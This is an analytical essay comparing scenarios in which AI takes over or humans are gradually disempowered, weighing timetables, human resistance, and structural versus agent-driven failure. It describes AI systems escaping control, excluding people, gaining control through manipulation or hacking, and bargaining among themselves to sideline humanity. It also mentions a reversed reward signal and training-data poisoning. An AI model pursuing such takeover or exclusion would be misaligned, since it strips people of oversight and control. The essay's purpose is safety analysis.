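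Christiano expected people to use the time well. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published in 2021, is more pessimistic than Christiano's own expectations, mainly because the people in it make so little progress on alignment. In a discussion of the story, Christiano thought that a takeoff lasting several years would probably give AI systems time to solve alignment or help people find another way out. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly guessed that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, but said that a window of that length made the question much harder to analyse.

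*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that people may respond extremely badly. It cites an accident at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the reward signal in a model's training. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The accident shows that people can miss a problem for a night, which is long enough to matter in a very fast story, but it is much weaker evidence that they would ignore a failing economy for twenty years.

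### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and include only feedback that makes things worse. In these stories, companies get richer, buy political influence and get richer still, but public anger never grows large enough to reverse the process. Jedlička makes the same criticism of philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

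New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to divide people into a bloc whose livelihoods depend on it and another that has lost work or autonomy because of it. The second bloc might be better organised than the machine-breakers were, since many of its members would be highly skilled professionals. Political systems would also adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union strongly protects employment and the Chinese government tightly controls companies, so Jedlička thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

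Jedlička also thinks resistance could come before the technology people fear. If enough people believe superintelligence is near, they may act as though it had already arrived, much as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He calls this a "social singularity". The conflict could stop AI development, or AI companies could win it and become harder to challenge.

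The criticism applies less to Christiano's Part I and version 1c of the Production Web, where both authors expect resistance and explain why it fails. Part I has populist movements, and in version 1c people ask their governments to shut the companies down. The criticism applies more to Kulveit and colleagues, who say more about why people might not coordinate than about what happens if they try. Jedlička is right that a fuller account would need to cover both.

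Christiano and Kulveit et al. think ambiguity, prosperity and dependence weaken the response. In Christiano's 2021 story, people are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have, and they no longer react to warnings. Kulveit et al. expect strong growth to hide the loss of human influence, and think that decision-makers who resist automation will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Once people depend on AI systems for food and electricity, they cannot stop the systems without hurting themselves.

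Citizens take time to become contented or dependent. Society can't become dependent on new automated farms within months, and in a rapid industrial boom the prices of many physical goods may rise before they fall. A story that lasts only a few months therefore can't rely much on contentment or dependence, but it doesn't need to, because citizens have no time to organise a response.

Some people have already begun to resist AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, organised attempts to sabotage leading AI models by "poisoning" their training data, and strikes by workers in creative industries who demanded protective rules.

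The protesters acted without waiting for AI to run the economy, but writers can easily see how AI might threaten their income. The protests don't show that people would notice a bank letting AI approve its loans, let alone object to it. Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, but argues that they could grow quickly.

Protest can move faster than legislation. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig began in September 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Many people join a protest only when enough others have joined, so a movement can stay small for years and then grow rapidly within weeks. Jedlička therefore thinks events could follow the gradual disempowerment story for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them. But East Germany's government depended on soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot. Even a fast-growing revolt would be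 less likely to succeed once governments have automated their security forces.

### The mechanisms on four timetables

The table below applies four timetables to the main mechanisms in the stories. Each timetable starts when AI can do most office work and ends at the point of no return. Voting and lawmaking keep their present speed in all four. The entries are judgements based on the arguments and estimates for each story, since nobody has observed any of these processes from beginning to end.

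| Mechanism and story | About 20 years | About 5 years | 1 to 2 years | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift (Christiano) | Works: AI spreads widely, but people can repair many faults | Works: faults appear faster than people can repair them | Weakens: mostly affects software, finance and AI research | Weakens: mostly inside AI laboratories |
| Competition between firms (Production Web) | Works: automated firms can replace others or buy them | Works if large existing firms convert | Weakens: contracts and regulation still protect many firms | Disappears for most firms, but continues between laboratories and armies |
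| Loss of bargaining power (gradual disempowerment) | Works: wages lose importance over several elections | Works if automation is broad: voters may get one useful election | Weakens: most people still do necessary work | Disappears: employers and armies still need people |
| Cultural change (gradual disempowerment) | Works: a generation can grow up with AI | Weakens: users' habits change, but few children have grown up | Weakens: mainly persuasion and emotional attachment | Nearly disappears: only persuasion has time to work |
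| Physical independence (final stage of several stories) | Works: machines can build most of what they need | Weakens: possible only with very fast construction | Disappears with known industrial methods | Disappears with known industrial methods |
| Failed correction (all the stories) | Weakens: people must fail many times | Works: time for perhaps one major reform | Works: most laws come too late | Works: nobody has time to agree on a response |

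Failed correction becomes more likely as the timetable gets shorter, while most of the other mechanisms get weaker. Five years may therefore be the worst case for a structural failure. Firms could delegate a great deal of work in that time, but governments might get only one serious attempt to change course. Over twenty years, the mechanisms develop more fully, but people have far more opportunities to interrupt them.

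The entries for five years assume that adoption speeds up. Someone who wants to use AI in a warehouse or a hospital now has to understand the work well enough to fit the system to it. Christiano suggested in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI could eventually do this too. That would remove one of the slowest human steps, and firms could convert to AI much faster than they have so far. Otherwise, the five-year version of the Production Web would probably reach only the industries that already do most of their work on computers.

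Whether machines can physically do without people matters less than the table might suggest, because people can lose control while machines still depend on them. The human drivers who deliver food for an AI-run company could strike, for example, but they would have to know what to demand and be willing to interrupt their own food supply.

A faster story also leaves people more of what they would need to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanent disempowerment requires people to delegate authority and also lose every realistic way of getting it back, such as the right to overrule a system or the ability to replace it. The schools that trained human managers may have closed after twenty years, but after one year the former managers are still looking for jobs. If they can't take their jobs back, something must be actively keeping them out. That could be competitors, employers or the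 law, but the shorter the story, the more likely it is to be the AI systems themselves.

### Where a structural story becomes a takeover

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea of robust agent-agnostic processes, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that a failure is structural when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular agents do. To understand such a failure, one would ask whether the market had monopolies, unions or effective regulators, and pay less attention to what any single firm chose to do.

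One way to apply the test is to imagine a competitor in the leading company's place. If events would still end the same way, the failure is structural. If the outcome depends on the goals or abilities of one company's system, the story is closer to the older one about a single machine.

A shorter timetable can move a story across this boundary by letting one developer pull far ahead. If AI makes technology advance a hundred times as fast, a one-year lead becomes as large as a hundred-year lead is today. But if rivals could also copy and adapt a hundred times as fast, a one-year lead would be as hard to keep as a hundred-year lead is today. Clarke and Martin expected AI to speed up the sharing of improvements too, but less than development, because sharing depends on the slower human economy. Faster progress therefore makes it less likely that many AI systems will share power, though Clarke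 and Martin could not say by how much.

It is also unclear how large a lead one developer would need. By economic reasoning, it would need a large share of the world's resources. But Clarke and Martin noted that Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 and was responsible for millions of deaths within 25 years. An AI system might also need only one exceptional skill, such as manipulation or hacking, to take control of rivals with more resources.

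A leading developer would still face practical delays. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* points out that physical products need several rounds of design, customer trials and regulatory approval. Meanwhile, competitors would lobby for restrictions. According to the essay, the first developer of human-level AI would probably have a monopoly for only a relatively short time, so rivals may catch up before it can sell much. These delays would not protect anyone against a system that could take control through software alone.

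A story can also stop being structural while many systems still compete, if the systems' own abilities explain the outcome better than the incentives around them do. From about day 60 of the flash economy, the DAOs' superhuman skill seems to matter more than their rivalry, so most of that story is closer to a takeover by several machines than to a market failure.

A structural failure could happen quickly. Clarke and Martin describe an automated war in which each country's AI faithfully pursues its operators' goals, but the systems misjudge each other and their own chances of winning. They commit to fighting, and the war destroys both sides. It might last only hours, but it results from the relationship between the countries, and replacing either system with another of the same kind would not prevent it.

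### A takeoff of a few years

The blogger Scott Alexander, with help from Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, described how AI might take over during the kind of takeoff that Davidson's model predicts. In his scenario, progress is continuous, and people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants. This takes perhaps three or four years, after which AI is so far beyond people that human decisions no longer matter.

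In the best version, people ask AI for a way to stay safe while they can still control AI, and the plan works. In another, AI systems end up with slightly wrong goals, but their aims vary so much that they find ordinary law and property useful and leave people some rights. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like this at about 5%. In the worst version, AI systems form factions that bargain with each other, and people become an expendable minority among much stronger powers.

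Alexander compared that version with European colonisation. A local leader losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in exchange for soldiers, and the other side would turn to the French. People could see where this was leading but did not coordinate well enough to stop it. In the same way, the United States might put AI in charge of a few important tasks to get ahead of China, and China would do the same, and there might never be a moment when AI rebelled.

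This part of the story passes Gilbert's test. Each side delegates because its rival does, so it would work with other countries and other AI companies. It also fits into a few years, because governments only have to hand over the decisions that matter most to their security, without replacing every worker or waiting for voters to forget their political habits.

The ending is less clearly structural. Kokotajlo imagined that three to ten companies would train the large models and that all copies of one model would have similar values. Millions of assistants might then behave like a few powerful actors. If those actors agree to exclude people, their goals and abilities explain the outcome better than competition between human firms does. More varied models might give people more chances to find allies, although Kokotajlo thought deliberately creating that variety would help only a little.

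Competition explains why companies built such systems and why governments trusted them, but that isn't enough to make this ending structural. Almost any AI takeover would have some competition behind it. By that standard, even the older story of one rebellious machine would be structural if competition had rushed its developer.

Often both causes are necessary. Critch quotes an example from the research group AI Impacts in which a man called Bob uses a misaligned AI to build a successful business, and the AI gains control of the future. This result depends on both Bob's willingness to ignore the harm and the AI's bad goals. Structural failure is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it is more useful to ask which change would have prevented the disaster. An agreement between the laboratories to slow down might have worked two years before a system was ready for release, when competition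 was the main reason for haste. Once governments had trusted that system with their armies, it would have been too late for such an agreement, and only better alignment could have helped.
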